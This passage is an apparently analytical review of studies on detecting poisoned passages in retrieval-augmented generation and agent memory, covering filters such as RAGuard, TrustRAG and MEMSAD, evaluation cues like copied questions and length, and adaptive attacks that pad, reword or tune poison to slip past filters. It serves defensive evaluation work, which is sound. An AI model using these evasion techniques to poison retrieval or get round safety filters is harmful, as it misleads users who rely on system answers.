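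| Learned detector | 1.5% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% | 2.5% / 1.7% | 0.2% / 5.9% |

On the medical collection, four of the eight systems caught every poisoned passage, but counting words did just as well and removed no clean passages, so near-perfect detection there is not evidence that a filter can recognise a false claim. On Natural Questions, searching passages for the question caught more poison than RAGuard and removed less clean text. This search can miss a passage planted for a different question, which may explain its 7.7% result on legal contracts.

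The length check on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.806 but was useless at an FPR of 5%, where it missed all the poison. The AUROC was this high because the poison is shorter than most Wikipedia passages, but enough clean passages are even shorter to use up the 5% of false positives allowed.

A few results are better than those of the simple checks. At an FPR of 5%, the learned detector missed 0.5% of the poisoned passages in the legal collection, compared with 3.9% for the question check. The gap was much smaller on the financial collection, where the detector missed 1.7% and the question check missed 2.2%.

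### What 21 published evaluations tested

Kumar and Sahaym then looked for the same cues in 21 published evaluations of defences. They read the papers, inspected released code and measured released poison where they could. In eight evaluations, they could verify that the poison contained the target question. The released code for three of those eight includes PoisonedRAG's own line for adding the question.

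Five more evaluations used poison that didn't contain the question but had a different cue. In four, each poisoned passage repeated a piece of text two to ten times. The fifth tested D-SCAN, which looks for poison in the generator's attention. The poisoned passages in that test had 119 to 162 words and every clean passage had 100, so word count alone detected the poison with an AUROC of 0.999. Two other evaluations used poison with neither kind of cue, and six didn't publish enough to tell.

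Evaluations that name the same attack may also have tested different text. PoisonedRAG's public archive stores only the false claims, and its code adds the question to each claim when inserting it. For Natural Questions, containment is 0.00 for the archived texts and 1.00 for the inserted ones. A research group that loads the archive directly therefore tests an attack that is harder to detect than one that runs the code does. TrustRAG states that the question is removed by default, but Kumar and Sahaym found no such option in the released attack code.

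RAGuard is one of the six undetermined cases because no public code for it was found. Cheng and colleagues focus on the white-box attack, which can start from the question and then change its words, so their test poison may or may not have kept the question intact.

The survey also found that ten of the 21 evaluations give no FPR on clean text at the threshold they used. Kumar and Sahaym put the number at 12, apparently by adding the evaluation of RAGDefender, which gives a partial figure, and that of DRS, which gives only a target. Three of the 21 evaluations included a test without the copied question, but all three reported only attack success at one fixed threshold, so they don't show whether a different threshold would have helped.

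A cue in the test poison doesn't prove that a detector relied on it. To find out, an evaluator has to remove the cue and leave everything else the same.

### Deleting the copied question

The cleanest test in the study uses the Natural Questions passages that Zou and colleagues released. Kumar and Sahaym ran each filter on the passages with the question in front, then on the same passages without it. The detectors that give each passage a score changed as follows:

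| Detector | AUROC | Missed at its own threshold | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19.1% → 76.3% | 21.6% → 79.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.773 → 0.729 | 100% → 100% | 80.9% → 86.6% |
| DRS | 0.539 → 0.450 | 85.4% → 93.0% | 97.0% → 99.5% |
| Learned detector | 1.000 → 0.990 | 1.5% → 11.8% | 0% → 4.3% |
| Question check | 1.000 → 0.718 | 0% → 88.2% | 0% → 83.9% |

RAGuard's loss makes sense, because deleting the question weakens both its similarity test and its perplexity difference.

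The learned detector performed much better, although its training data contained no Natural Questions poison. Kumar and Sahaym attribute this to length, since the poisoned passages are short for this collection. Length can't be the whole explanation if the detector is simply more likely to flag shorter passages, because the length check missed every poisoned passage at an FPR of 5%. The network might have learned to flag a narrow band of lengths, or it might use the similarity among the five poisoned passages for each question.

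Miss rates rose less for filters that compare passages with one another than for RAGuard. TrustRAG's miss rate rose from 0% to 7.0%, and RAGDefender's from 4.5% to 17.2%, although RAGDefender's FPR also rose from 2.5% to 11.7%. Five versions of one false claim still resemble one another without the question. The exception is the near-duplicate filter, whose miss rate rose from 67.8% to 98.9%, presumably because the shared question had made many passages similar enough to count as duplicates.

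Deleting the question from the poisoned passages is a useful check only if the retriever still returns them. In this test, 93% of them still reached the top ten, compared with 99% before. The figure probably stayed this high because the collection is small. Zou and colleagues used collections of millions of passages. When they left out the question, the share of the top five places filled by poisoned passages halved on Natural Questions. On MS MARCO, that share fell from 89% to 36% and the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 57%, while retrieval on HotpotQA hardly changed.

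Leaving out the question can therefore make an attack much less effective, but RAGuard wouldn't necessarily miss 76% of the poison that is still retrieved from a large collection. Passages retrieved despite stronger competition are likely to be closer to the question, so RAGuard's similarity test might catch more of them.

### Matching lengths, and why the filler matters

For the second control, Kumar and Sahaym kept the question and padded each poisoned passage to a normal length for the collection. The extra words can change a detector's score, so they repeated the test with three kinds of filler: sentences from clean passages, the same words shuffled, and invented words.

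Perplexity is based on an average over the whole passage, so it depends on what kind of text is added to the poison as well as how much. Suppose a 40-word poisoned passage has a mean negative log-likelihood of 5.0. Adding 120 words of clean prose with a mean of 3.0 makes the passage look more ordinary by lowering its score to 3.5. If the 120 added words are instead shuffled, with a mean of 7.0, the score rises to 6.5 and the passage looks stranger.

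The results on the medical collection follow this pattern. The table gives miss rates at each defence's own threshold:

| Defence | No padding | Clean prose | Shuffled words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RAGuard | 0% | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DRS | 70.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| TrustRAG (clustering) | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| RAGDefender | 0% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
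| Learned detector | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Length check | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Question check | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

In an earlier draft of the preprint, Kumar and Sahaym presented the perplexity filter's failure as their main finding and attributed it to passage length. The shuffled filler disproved that explanation, because the filter caught every passage of the same length when the added words made no sense. They withdrew the claim, and their main finding is now that the learned detector fails with all three fillers.

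The withdrawal affects the explanation more than the practical risk. An attacker can still pad poison with clean prose, and the perplexity filter then misses over a third of it, whatever the reason. Shuffled filler is mainly a diagnostic tool, since an operator who also ran a perplexity filter would catch all the poison padded with it.

TrustRAG's result probably has another cause. TrustRAG relies on poisoned passages being similar to each other, and padding each one differently makes them less similar.

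Neither control is enough alone, because the important cue varies between collections. For the learned detector, deleting the question raised the miss rate by 0.9 percentage points on medical text and 42.1 on financial text. Matching lengths raised it by 98.3 points on medical text and 1.4 on financial text. An evaluator who ran just one of these controls on one collection could wrongly conclude that the detector was robust.

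Padding can also introduce a new cue. On the legal collection, it made the poison longer than almost every clean passage, so the length check's AUROC fell to about 0.02. Reversing the check would have raised its AUROC to about 0.98.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost signal

When a filter starts to miss poison, its scores may still separate poisoned from clean passages, with the threshold in the wrong place. Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse. If the scores no longer separate the two kinds of passage, which they call signal collapse, no threshold can help. Comparing the miss rate at the deployed threshold with the miss rate at a fixed FPR distinguishes the two:

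| Test | AUROC | Missed at its own threshold | Missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector, medical, invented words | 0.999 | 97.4% | 0% |
| Learned detector, medical, shuffled words | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Learned detector, medical, clean prose | 0.880 | 98.5% | 57.0% |
| Learned detector, medical, both cues removed | 0.483 | 100% | 95.7% |
| RAGuard, Natural Questions, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |

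In the preprint's main example, which uses shuffled words, the AUROC stayed at 0.953 while the deployed detector missed 98.6% of the poison. Invented words are an even clearer case, since the detector missed 97.4% even though the ranking was almost perfect. By contrast, RAGuard's miss rate was about as high at an FPR of 5% as at its own threshold, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

The learned detector used a fixed probability of 0.5 as its threshold and removed no clean passages in any of these medical tests. The padded poison fell below that threshold, even though most of it still scored above nearly all the clean text. A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores would probably have missed about a third of the poison with shuffled filler instead of almost all of it. The reported gap is therefore partly due to using a badly calibrated probability as the threshold. Monitoring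 clean text would not have revealed the failure, because the FPR stayed at zero.

Kumar and Sahaym tried a repair of this kind on the poison padded with clean prose, setting a new threshold from a quantile of clean scores on held-out queries. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the FPR rose by 1.47 percentage points. The miss rate remained high because the clean prose had also damaged the ranking. When they removed both cues, the same repair lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 points.

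They separate the two kinds of failure at a fall of 0.05 in AUROC, a cutoff they describe as a convention. With shuffled words, AUROC fell by 0.047, so the headline example only just counts as a misplaced threshold. With clean prose it fell by 0.12, so the case they partly repaired counts as the other kind of failure. Most cases are probably a mixture of the two, and the miss rate at an acceptable FPR is more useful to an operator than the label.

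Some tests left no usable signal. In the hardest control, Kumar and Sahaym changed only the target fact in a genuine passage, then matched its length. The learned detector's AUROC fell to 0.518 on Natural Questions and 0.511 on the financial collection, close to the 0.5 that random scores would give.

They also traced the misplaced threshold to a particular feature. During training, the network had learned that short passages are poisoned, so it treated a longer passage as probably clean. Without the length feature, its miss rate on medical poison with shuffled filler fell from 98.8% to 2.6%, and its AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.999. (These figures come from a separate set of three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.)

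A gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, didn't fail in this way when trained on the same features. It caught all the medical poison padded with clean prose or shuffled words, without removing any clean text. The copied question was still in those passages, and the tree model may have relied on it more heavily than the neural network did. When both cues were gone, the tree model missed all the poison at its own threshold and 93% of it at an FPR of 5%. The large gap between ranking and decision therefore appeared only in the neural network, but the loss of signal affected both models.

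### How far the results reach

The test has only 40 questions per combination of collection and attack, and repeating it five times adds little because the retrieved passages were almost the same each time. Forty questions are still enough to support the main result for RAGuard. Even if RAGuard caught or missed all the poisoned passages for a question together, the 95% intervals for its miss rate would be roughly 7% to 31% when the poison includes the question and 63% to 89% when it doesn't. Smaller differences, such as a miss rate of 0% against 2.5%, could easily be due to chance.

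The study also used a single small retriever, with no second model to rerank the results. Its collections have tens of thousands of passages, while other work often uses millions. The study inserted the poison as finished passages, but a real system would usually split an attacker's document into pieces like any other. Splitting would remove part of the length cue for long documents but not for a single 42-word text.

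Re-implementation adds another uncertainty. On Natural Questions, RAGuard's miss rate in this study was about five times the rate in tests by Cheng and colleagues, who focused on white-box poison. Kumar and Sahaym used released code as well only for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. They left GMTP out of the comparison, though they acknowledge they could have tested it on their computer.

Kumar and Sahaym make the broader claim that containment and length overlap predict where detectors will do suspiciously well. They present this as a hypothesis about whole collections, and their data don't support a stronger claim. Containment was 1.00 in all four collections, so only length overlap could explain differences between them, and four collections are too few to validate a predictor. For individual combinations of collection, attack and defence, the predicted direction of change was wrong in 40 of 90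 cases, while random guessing would be wrong in about 45.

An appendix to the preprint discloses that a conference rejected an earlier version, which proposed a defence, and that an audit of its code then found serious errors, including a baseline trained on the test collection with the correct labels. The researchers withdrew all of that version's numerical results and rewrote the experiments. They now propose no defence, partly because an attacker who tuned passages against their detector got nearly all of them past it. Their disclosure makes the new results easier to check, but other researchers have not yet reproduced them.

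### Six rules for reporting a filter

Kumar and Sahaym end with six rules for evaluations of retrieval-stage filters:

1. Report containment, length overlap and the clean spread next to every AUROC, and measure them on the passages as inserted.
2. Run at least two controls and report those that change nothing. If a control adds text, repeat it with meaningless filler.
3. Report the miss rate and FPR at the threshold meant for use. For a detector that outputs probabilities, add the expected calibration error at the test's actual prevalence.
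4. Give the number of distinct scores beside any result that depends on a threshold.
5. Compare filters at the same FPR or over a range of stated costs. Don't treat a zero miss rate as detection if the filter removes more than half of the clean text.
6. For any edit that seems to evade a filter, report how many passages the retriever still returns and whether they still contain the false claim.

The rules on error rates are the most valuable and the easiest to justify, since they don't depend on the preprint's own results. However, matching the false-positive rate requires an adjustable score, and four of the eight systems in the study return only a decision. For those four, an evaluator has to report both error rates and accept that some comparisons will be inconclusive. The expected calibration error deserves less weight because, when poison is rare, it can be low even for a detector that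 catches nothing.

The rule on retrieval prevents readers from overestimating an attack based on the miss rate alone. On the medical collection, after Kumar and Sahaym removed both cues, the learned detector missed all the poison that reached it. But the retriever returned only 18% of the edited passages, so the attack was far less successful than the 100% miss rate suggests.

Containment and length overlap are easy to compute, and Kumar and Sahaym provide a script for them, but good values prove little. Containment detects only exact copies of the target question. If that question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", a passage that asks "Who is the current CEO of OpenAI?" has a containment of zero, although its embedding is almost as close to the query as an exact copy's would be.

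The two measurements, containment and length overlap, also miss cues that exist only in a group of passages. Neither changes when an attacker plants more passages of the same kind, but Dahal and Xiong found that detectors based on retrieval scores can fail when poisoned passages dominate the retrieved results. An evaluation should therefore also vary the number of poisoned passages per question, although the rules don't require this.

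Running several controls is more informative than measuring the poison because it shows what each filter loses. It takes more work, since the evaluator has to edit the poison, re-index it and check that the retriever still returns it. The number of distinct scores is much less useful, because a detector can produce hundreds with none near the threshold.

The rules also don't require reporting the FPR on ordinary queries. The clean passages in this study were retrieved for targeted questions, often alongside five poisoned ones. Most queries in a real system retrieve no poison, and a filter that compares passages with one another can behave very differently when all of them are clean.

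## Attackers who know the filter

Kumar and Sahaym chose the edits for their controls in advance, but a real attacker can choose passages after the operator has set the threshold. The attacker determines how poisoned passages score by writing them, and both the TPR and the AUROC depend on those scores. A TPR of 95% or an AUROC of 0.99 therefore applies to a filter tested against one particular attack. The FPR of a content-based detector depends much less on the attacker, because the operator chooses the scoring method and threshold, and the collection determines how clean passages score. With a set-level filter, the attacker can affect the FPR too, because planted passages change the group that the filter compares.

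### The defender moves first

Gowda describes the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender commits to a score and a threshold. The attacker then plants the set of passages P that works best against them. In a slightly simplified form, the defender tries to minimise:

(the maximum over P of the share of target questions for which poison gets past the filter and into the results) + λ × FPR

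Here λ is the weight the defender gives to false removals. A test with a fixed attack measures the attacker's success for a single P, so it can underestimate the maximum but can't overestimate it. Suppose filter A catches 95% of the poisoned passages in a published attack but only 10% in the best attack against A, while filter B catches 80% in the published attack and 60% in the best attack against B. If both filters have the same FPR, A looks better on the published attack, but B is the safer choice against an attacker who knows the filter.

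Gowda assumes, to simplify the game, that changing a passage's embedding doesn't change how well its content works on the model. This is reasonable for the attacks Gowda studied, which plant fixed commands or triggers, but less so for false claims, since rewording a claim to pass a filter could also make it less convincing.

In this game, a defence has to be judged against the attacker's best response before it can be called optimal. Gowda describes a combination of defences as the defender's ideal equilibrium because it caught every poisoned entry from three attacks without flagging a clean one. Those attacks existed before the defence, so they may not be the best responses to it. The combination also relies on a watermark that the operator adds to legitimate entries, which works only if the operator controls everything that enters the memory.

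### What a fair test has to check

Kumar and Sahaym assume that the attacker knows the filter's algorithm and thresholds, a standard assumption in security. They count an adapted passage as a success only if the retriever still returns it, it still carries the false claim, and the filter lets it through.

Their hardest edited passages show how much the retrieval condition matters. The figures are for their learned detector, and the last column is the product of the other two:

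| Collection | Still retrieved | Missed by the filter, of those retrieved | Retrieved and missed, of all planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 86.2% | 94.8% | 81.7% |
| Medical | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Legal | 75.7% | 49.7% | 37.6% |

A test can also be too easy on the filter. An attacker can always use the original passages, so a well-tuned attack should do at least as well as an untuned one. If the tuned attack does worse, the evaluator has not found the strongest attack.

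Cheng and colleagues ran two tests of RAGuard that they call adaptive. The first used poisoned passages that GPT-4 had rewritten, and the second used passages that people had rewritten to resemble clean text. The miss rates were:

| Dataset | Original PoisonedRAG | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MS MARCO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
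| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

RAGuard caught the passages rewritten by people more often than the originals on all three datasets, so that test can't represent the best an attacker could do. It caught the GPT-4 passages about as often as the originals. In their instruction to GPT-4, Cheng and colleagues didn't mention the filter or ask for text that resembles clean passages, and neither test used RAGuard's scores or thresholds to improve the poison. The FPR on Natural Questions was also higher in both tests (9.7% and 5.3%) than for the original attack (2.8%), so the miss rates aren't strictly comparable.

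These tests suggest that rewriting alone won't necessarily defeat RAGuard, but they don't show that it withstands attackers who know how it works. Kumar and Sahaym's re-implementation missed most of the poisoned passages once they deleted the copied question, an edit they didn't need to tune against the filter.

### Similarity and rank

A poisoned passage works only if the retriever returns it, which restricts the attacker. An edit that makes the passage look less suspicious may also make it less similar to the question, and then the retriever may not return it. Gowda presents a theorem describing such a restriction for MEMSAD, which screens new entries in an AI agent's memory.

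Let R be the cosine similarity between a new entry's embedding and that of the most similar past query. Suppose the filter's score is D = g(R), where g is a function that always rises with R. By the chain rule:

∇D = g′(R) × ∇R, with g′(R) > 0

The gradients of the suspicion score and the similarity point in the same direction, so any small change to the embedding that lowers the first also lowers the second. MEMSAD's basic score is R itself. Gowda concludes that lowering the risk of detection "necessarily degrades retrieval rank".

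The theorem assumes that embeddings have length one and that the attacker can move them smoothly. Neither assumption matters much for the basic score, because D and R are the same number. Any change to the text that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount.

A filter that uses only similarity can't block every retrievable poisoned entry without also rejecting relevant clean ones, because a poisoned entry can score below the threshold and still outrank the clean entries. Suppose the filter rejects entries with similarity above 0.70, and the five clean entries most similar to a query score from 0.68 down to 0.60. A poisoned entry at 0.71 is rejected, but one at 0.69 passes and ranks first. To exclude every poisoned entry that could reach the top five, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.60, and the filter would then also reject the clean entries that score above 0.60,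 which are the most relevant ones in the memory.

The theorem also concerns similarity to past queries, while the attacker targets a future one. If the target question is unlike any past query, an entry can be very close to that question and still get a low score.

The theorem does not cover MEMSAD's deployed score, because that score averages an entry's highest similarity to any past query with its mean similarity to all of them. An entry closer to one past query can therefore get a lower score and seem less suspicious. Suppose there are two past queries whose embeddings are perpendicular. An entry with similarities of 0.95 and 0.32 to them scores 0.79, while an entry identical to the first query has similarities of 1 and 0 and scores only 0.75.

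Gowda extends the result to the deployed score by assuming that the gradients of its two parts never oppose each other too strongly, but that assumption fails between the two entries in this example. The proof also has a second gap. Gowda shows that the gradients of the deployed score and R have a positive inner product, so the angle between them is less than 90°, and infers that any step that lowers either the score or R lowers both. But if the angle is 60°, some steps lower one and raise the other.

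The theorem's converse is that any detector whose score doesn't always rise with R can be evaded at some pair of retrieval and detection thresholds. This covers perplexity, DRS and most learned scores. But the thresholds are chosen to make the proof work, so it doesn't show that an attacker can evade a particular filter at the threshold its operator uses.

### The rewording gap

Gowda reports that the guarantee no longer holds when an attacker rewords an entry. If each change of wording moves the embedding by at most ε, then r changes alter the entry's similarity to the query and its score by at most r × ε each. When ε is small, the similarity barely changes.

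In tests on three attacks, 80% to 100% of the reworded entries evaded MEMSAD, and the agent retrieved poison as often as before. The similarities fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Gowda attributes the mismatch with the theorem, which covers smooth changes, to words changing in discrete steps. But the basic score equals the similarity for any text, so discrete changes can't make the two differ. A more likely explanation is that a small fall in similarity can take an entry below the threshold without lowering its rank enough to remove it from the results.

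The evasion rates also overstate how much the rewording achieved. In Gowda's main results, MEMSAD already missed 100%, 60% and 80% of the original entries from the three attacks, compared with 100%, 80% and 100% after rewording. The comparison is rough because the main tests planted only 5, 10 and 15 entries and the settings differ between tests. With a different calibration, for example, MEMSAD caught all the original entries from the first attack. For the two attacks where the miss rate rose, the agent retrieved poison for only 14% and 7% of the target queries before rewording, so keeping that rate was a modest achievement.

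Gowda also claims that the filter is certain to detect a poisoned entry if its similarity to the target query exceeds that of every benign reference entry by a set margin. The reworded entries from the second attack had a gap of 0.13, above the required 0.08, yet 80% of them evaded the filter. Unless 0.13 is an average that includes gaps below 0.08, the guarantee doesn't hold for the filter as tested.

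Adding a measure of the wording itself raised MEMSAD's TPR on the third attack from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from 0% to 40% for the reworded ones. The rewording was aimed at the old score, so this test doesn't show how well the new version would do against an attacker who knew about the added measure.

### Why a decisive passage might stand out

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Through the Stealth Lens* that if most retrieved passages support the correct answer but the generator still gives the attacker's answer, a few poisoned passages must have had an unusually large influence. That influence should leave a trace, even when the passages read like clean text.

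They look for the trace in the generator's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each word of the prompt as it writes each word of the answer. For each passage, they add up the attention that the answer gives to it, either over all its words or over the few that receive the most. They then divide by the total for all passages:

attention share of a passage = its attention / total attention over the retrieved passages

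Their filter removes the passage with the largest share of attention and repeats this until the variance of the shares, measured in percent, falls below 26.2 or it has removed the maximum number of passages. If ten passages are retrieved and nine have equal shares, the variance exceeds this limit when the tenth receives more than about 25% of the attention. Five poisoned passages with 15% each and five others with 5% each would stay below the limit, with a variance of 25, although the poisoned passages would together receive 75% of the attention.

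Choudhary and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, that the clean passages agree on the correct answer, and that at least two of them support it. If only one did, it could receive the most attention, and the filter might remove it. These conditions won't hold for every question, because PoisonedRAG's five passages often fill most of the top five places and some questions have few correct passages in the collection.

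To define stealth precisely, Choudhary and colleagues use a game. An arbiter retrieves one set of passages from the clean collection and another from the poisoned one, and gives both to the defender in random order. The defender has to guess which set contains poison. The defender's advantage is:

advantage = |P(correct guess) − ½|

An attack is perfectly stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has any advantage over guessing. The defender in the experiments picked the set with the higher variance in attention and was right in 78% of cases on average, an advantage of 0.28. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 99% across combinations of model, dataset and attack. Some of the low results are based on few cases, because the experiments counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

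This success rate is like an AUROC calculated for each question and then averaged. A deployed filter never sees the clean version of a poisoned set, so it has to compare the variance with a fixed threshold. The 78% doesn't show how many attacks it would catch that way.

The general argument is more convincing than the use of attention to measure influence. Under the stated assumptions, poison that changes the answer must have influenced it, but attention measures influence only roughly, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave open whether an attack could have an influence that no practical filter could compute. The argument doesn't apply to filters such as RAGuard, which don't use the answer.

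Attacks designed to test the filter tried to produce the attacker's answer while keeping the attention variance low. They succeeded in up to 35% of cases. In the main tests, ordinary attacks succeeded against the same filter about 5% to 7% of the time, averaged over models. The adapted attacks needed access to the model's internals and the exact clean passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question.

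Choudhary and colleagues call this an extreme limit rather than a practical threat. It does require extreme access, but an attacker with that access might succeed more than 35% of the time with a better search. They also tested only 20 questions per dataset. If 35% means seven successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 59%.

### An attack tuned to one scorer

The filter did much worse in Kumar and Sahaym's adaptive test. They adapted poisoned Natural Questions passages to their own learned detector, and 97.7% got past it, up from 3.0% before the adaptation. The same detector had ranked the unadapted passages almost perfectly.

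The simulated attacker saw only whether the filter let a passage through, not the passage's score. Keeping the scores and threshold secret would therefore not have prevented the attack. Limiting how often outsiders can check whether the filter removes a passage might make such an attack harder, but Kumar and Sahaym don't test that.

The 97.7% figure is based only on the filter's decisions, so the share of passages that also stay retrievable and keep their claim can be no higher. It applies to one detector on one collection. A different detector trained on the same features might fail less often or need a different attack.

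Kumar and Sahaym ran the adapted passages, without further changes, through the other defences. The miss rates ranged from 6.9% to 100%, and the filter with the lowest rate also removed almost every clean passage. A high miss rate in this test is evidence of a weakness, because the attacker hadn't aimed at that filter. The test gives little evidence of how a filter with a low miss rate would do against passages tuned to it.

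## From removed passages to correct answers

A poisoned passage that gets past the filter doesn't always change the answer, and removing one doesn't always restore the correct answer. Three other measures come closer to what users experience, and none can be calculated from the TPR alone. Exposure is the share of targeted queries for which at least one poisoned passage reaches the generator. The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary queries that the system answers correctly when the collection contains no poison.

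### What takes the place of a removed passage

When a filter removes a passage, the system can leave a gap or move up the next passage in the ranking. Suppose the generator reads five passages, and the poison is at ranks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The filter catches the first three poisoned passages, would miss the other two, and never removes a clean one:

| What the system does | Ranks the generator reads | Poisoned | Clean |
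|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Removes passages and leaves gaps | 4, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Removes passages and fills the gaps | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 3 |

The filter classifies each passage the same way in both cases, but the question is exposed to poisoned passages only if the system replaces the removed passages. This adds one clean passage and two poisoned ones that had ranked too low to reach the generator.

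If the filter removes every retrieved passage and the system retrieves no more, the generator has to decline or answer from its training. That training may well be enough to answer who runs OpenAI, but it can't cover later events.

### Lower exposure without fewer hijacks

SearchInject fills the gaps. It goes through the top 100 pages in order, skips those that score above its frozen threshold, and stops when it has ten. Zhou and colleagues tested 300 queries against four types of malicious page, which gives 1,200 cases for each retrieval method. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the query, latent semantic analysis (LSA) uses patterns of words that occur together, and the hybrid averages the two scores. Exposure here means that the malicious page is among the ten pages in the context:

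| Retrieval method | Exposure without filter | Exposure with filter | Clean nDCG@10 without filter | Clean nDCG@10 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| Hybrid | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 | 0.459 |
| LSA | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 | 0.299 |

The fall for BM25 is at least 63 percentage points even with a very cautious 95% interval, which counts 300 queries instead of 1,200 cases. With BM25, 8% of pages with stuffed titles still got through, compared with 23% of "doorway" pages, which open with a summary written for the query.

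A filter can also reduce exposure by suppressing useful pages. A version that used only the search-abuse score had an average exposure of 14.4%, slightly below the full system's 14.9%. But it reduced clean nDCG@10 by 0.111, compared with 0.001 for the full system, so much of its protection came this way.

To see whether lower exposure changed the answers, Zhou and colleagues selected 104 cases in which the malicious page was among the top five results. The filter removed the page in 83 of them. They gave the filtered and unfiltered results to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, with two prompts each. No output contained a confirmed hijack, even without the filter. Four cases remained unresolved in each setting.

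The filter therefore had no confirmed hijacks to prevent, so the test can't show a fall in attack success. It also doesn't show that the planted instructions were harmless. Some asked for tasks such as encrypting text, which a small model may attempt and get wrong. The models gave the correct label for only 38% to 52% of the clean questions. The two people meant to judge the outputs were unavailable, so Zhou and colleagues used automatic checks, which they settled on after seeing preliminary labels.

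### When the filter empties the context

Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG's clustering stage and of RAGDefender on PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages. In one version of the test, each filter received only the top five passages for each of 100 questions, with nothing to replace those it removed. They ran it with and without the copied question in the poison:

| Filter | Copied question | Poisoned passages in the top five | Share removed | Poisoned passages left per question |
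|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Yes | 4.79 | 99.0% | 0.05 |
| TrustRAG | No | 2.40 | 85.0% | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender | Yes | 4.79 | 71.4% | 1.37 |
| RAGDefender | No | 2.40 | 59.6% | 0.97 |

RAGDefender has a lower TPR when the question is missing, but it leaves less poison in the context because the retriever returns only half as much. Comparing only the TPRs would suggest that the system had become less safe.

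TrustRAG's 99.0% needs a different caveat. For 84 of the 100 questions, it removed all five passages and left the generator with no context. Kumar and Sahaym object that the filter "blanks the context rather than discriminating within it". That is a fair description of the test, but emptying the context was usually the right decision, because all of the top five passages were poisoned for 86 questions. There were only 21 clean passages across all 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed two of them, so at least 82 of the 84 emptied contexts had contained only poisoned passages.

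The remedy is to screen more passages than the generator will read, as RAGuard does. In the version with ten passages per question, five of them clean, TrustRAG left about 4.4 clean passages and almost no poison. But real retrieval won't always supply five clean passages, and neither version measured whether the answers were correct.

The score-gap detector stopped 59 of 60 attacker answers by making the system abstain, so in those cases users were not misled but didn't get a correct answer either.

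False removals can also make the surviving poison more prominent. In Kumar and Sahaym's test with adapted passages, TrustRAG let through only 6 of 100 planted passages, but poison made up 9.5% of what the generator would have read. The share would have been roughly half that if TrustRAG had not also removed 49% of the clean passages. (The text of the preprint describes the lowest miss rate in this test as the result of blocking almost every clean passage, but the table gives 49%.)

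### What surviving poison does to the answer

Even a filter that removes every poisoned passage leaves some measured attack success, because the model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake without any attack. Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA outputs before they planted anything. With one PoisonedRAG passage per question, the number rose to 60. On Natural Questions, it rose from 2 to 64.

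Suppose a filter catches 90% of these passages at random, and removing one restores the clean results. The expected number of HotpotQA outputs with the attacker's answer is then:

0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 60 = 21.3

This is 65% lower than without the filter. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives 8.2, which is 87% lower. The filter has the same TPR in both cases, but it reduces attack success much more on Natural Questions because the model rarely gave the attacker's answer there by itself.

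The effect of a surviving passage also depends on what surrounds it. HotpotQA marks the passages that support each correct answer, so Dahal and Xiong could check how many of them were still in the top five beside the poison:

| Supporting passages still in the context | Questions | Outputs with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| Some | 57 | 31 (54%) |
| None | 22 | 19 (86%) |

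These groups are small, and questions whose supporting passages are hard to retrieve may be harder in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a filter can make the poisoned passages it misses more likely to succeed by removing clean passages that contradict them.

Dahal and Xiong also simulated perfect removal by deleting every poisoned passage without replacing it. With one planted passage per question, the attack had put the attacker's answer into 46 HotpotQA outputs that didn't contain it before. Deleting the passage removed the answer from 45 of them. With five planted passages per question, deletion removed it from 74 of 79 outputs. The poisoned passages had filled all five places in the context, so the model gave the attacker's answer in the other five cases without any passages.

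Removing the attacker's answer is easier than getting the correct one. With clean retrieval, only 16 of the 100 HotpotQA outputs matched the reference answer exactly, compared with 9 when one poisoned passage was present. A filter that perfectly restored the clean results would therefore add only seven exact matches, while removing 43 mentions of the attacker's answer. Exact matching rejects correct answers inside longer sentences, so true accuracy was probably higher in both conditions, but the model clearly made many mistakes unrelated to the poisoning.

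### Prevented and introduced answers

A defence can also cause the attacker's answer to appear where it hadn't before. To detect this, Dahal and Xiong save four outputs for each question, with clean or poisoned retrieval and with the defence off or on. The question, the attacker's answer and the model stay the same. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, the attacker's answer appeared in this many of the 100 outputs for a version of TrustRAG:

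| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned retrieval | 60 | 60 |

When TrustRAG was applied to poisoned retrieval, the attacker's answer disappeared from 20 outputs and appeared in 20 others, so the total number of outputs containing it did not change. Comparing only the totals would therefore hide 40 changed outputs. Counting only the prevented attacks would also be misleading, because TrustRAG would appear to stop a third of attacks and the 20 new ones would be left out.

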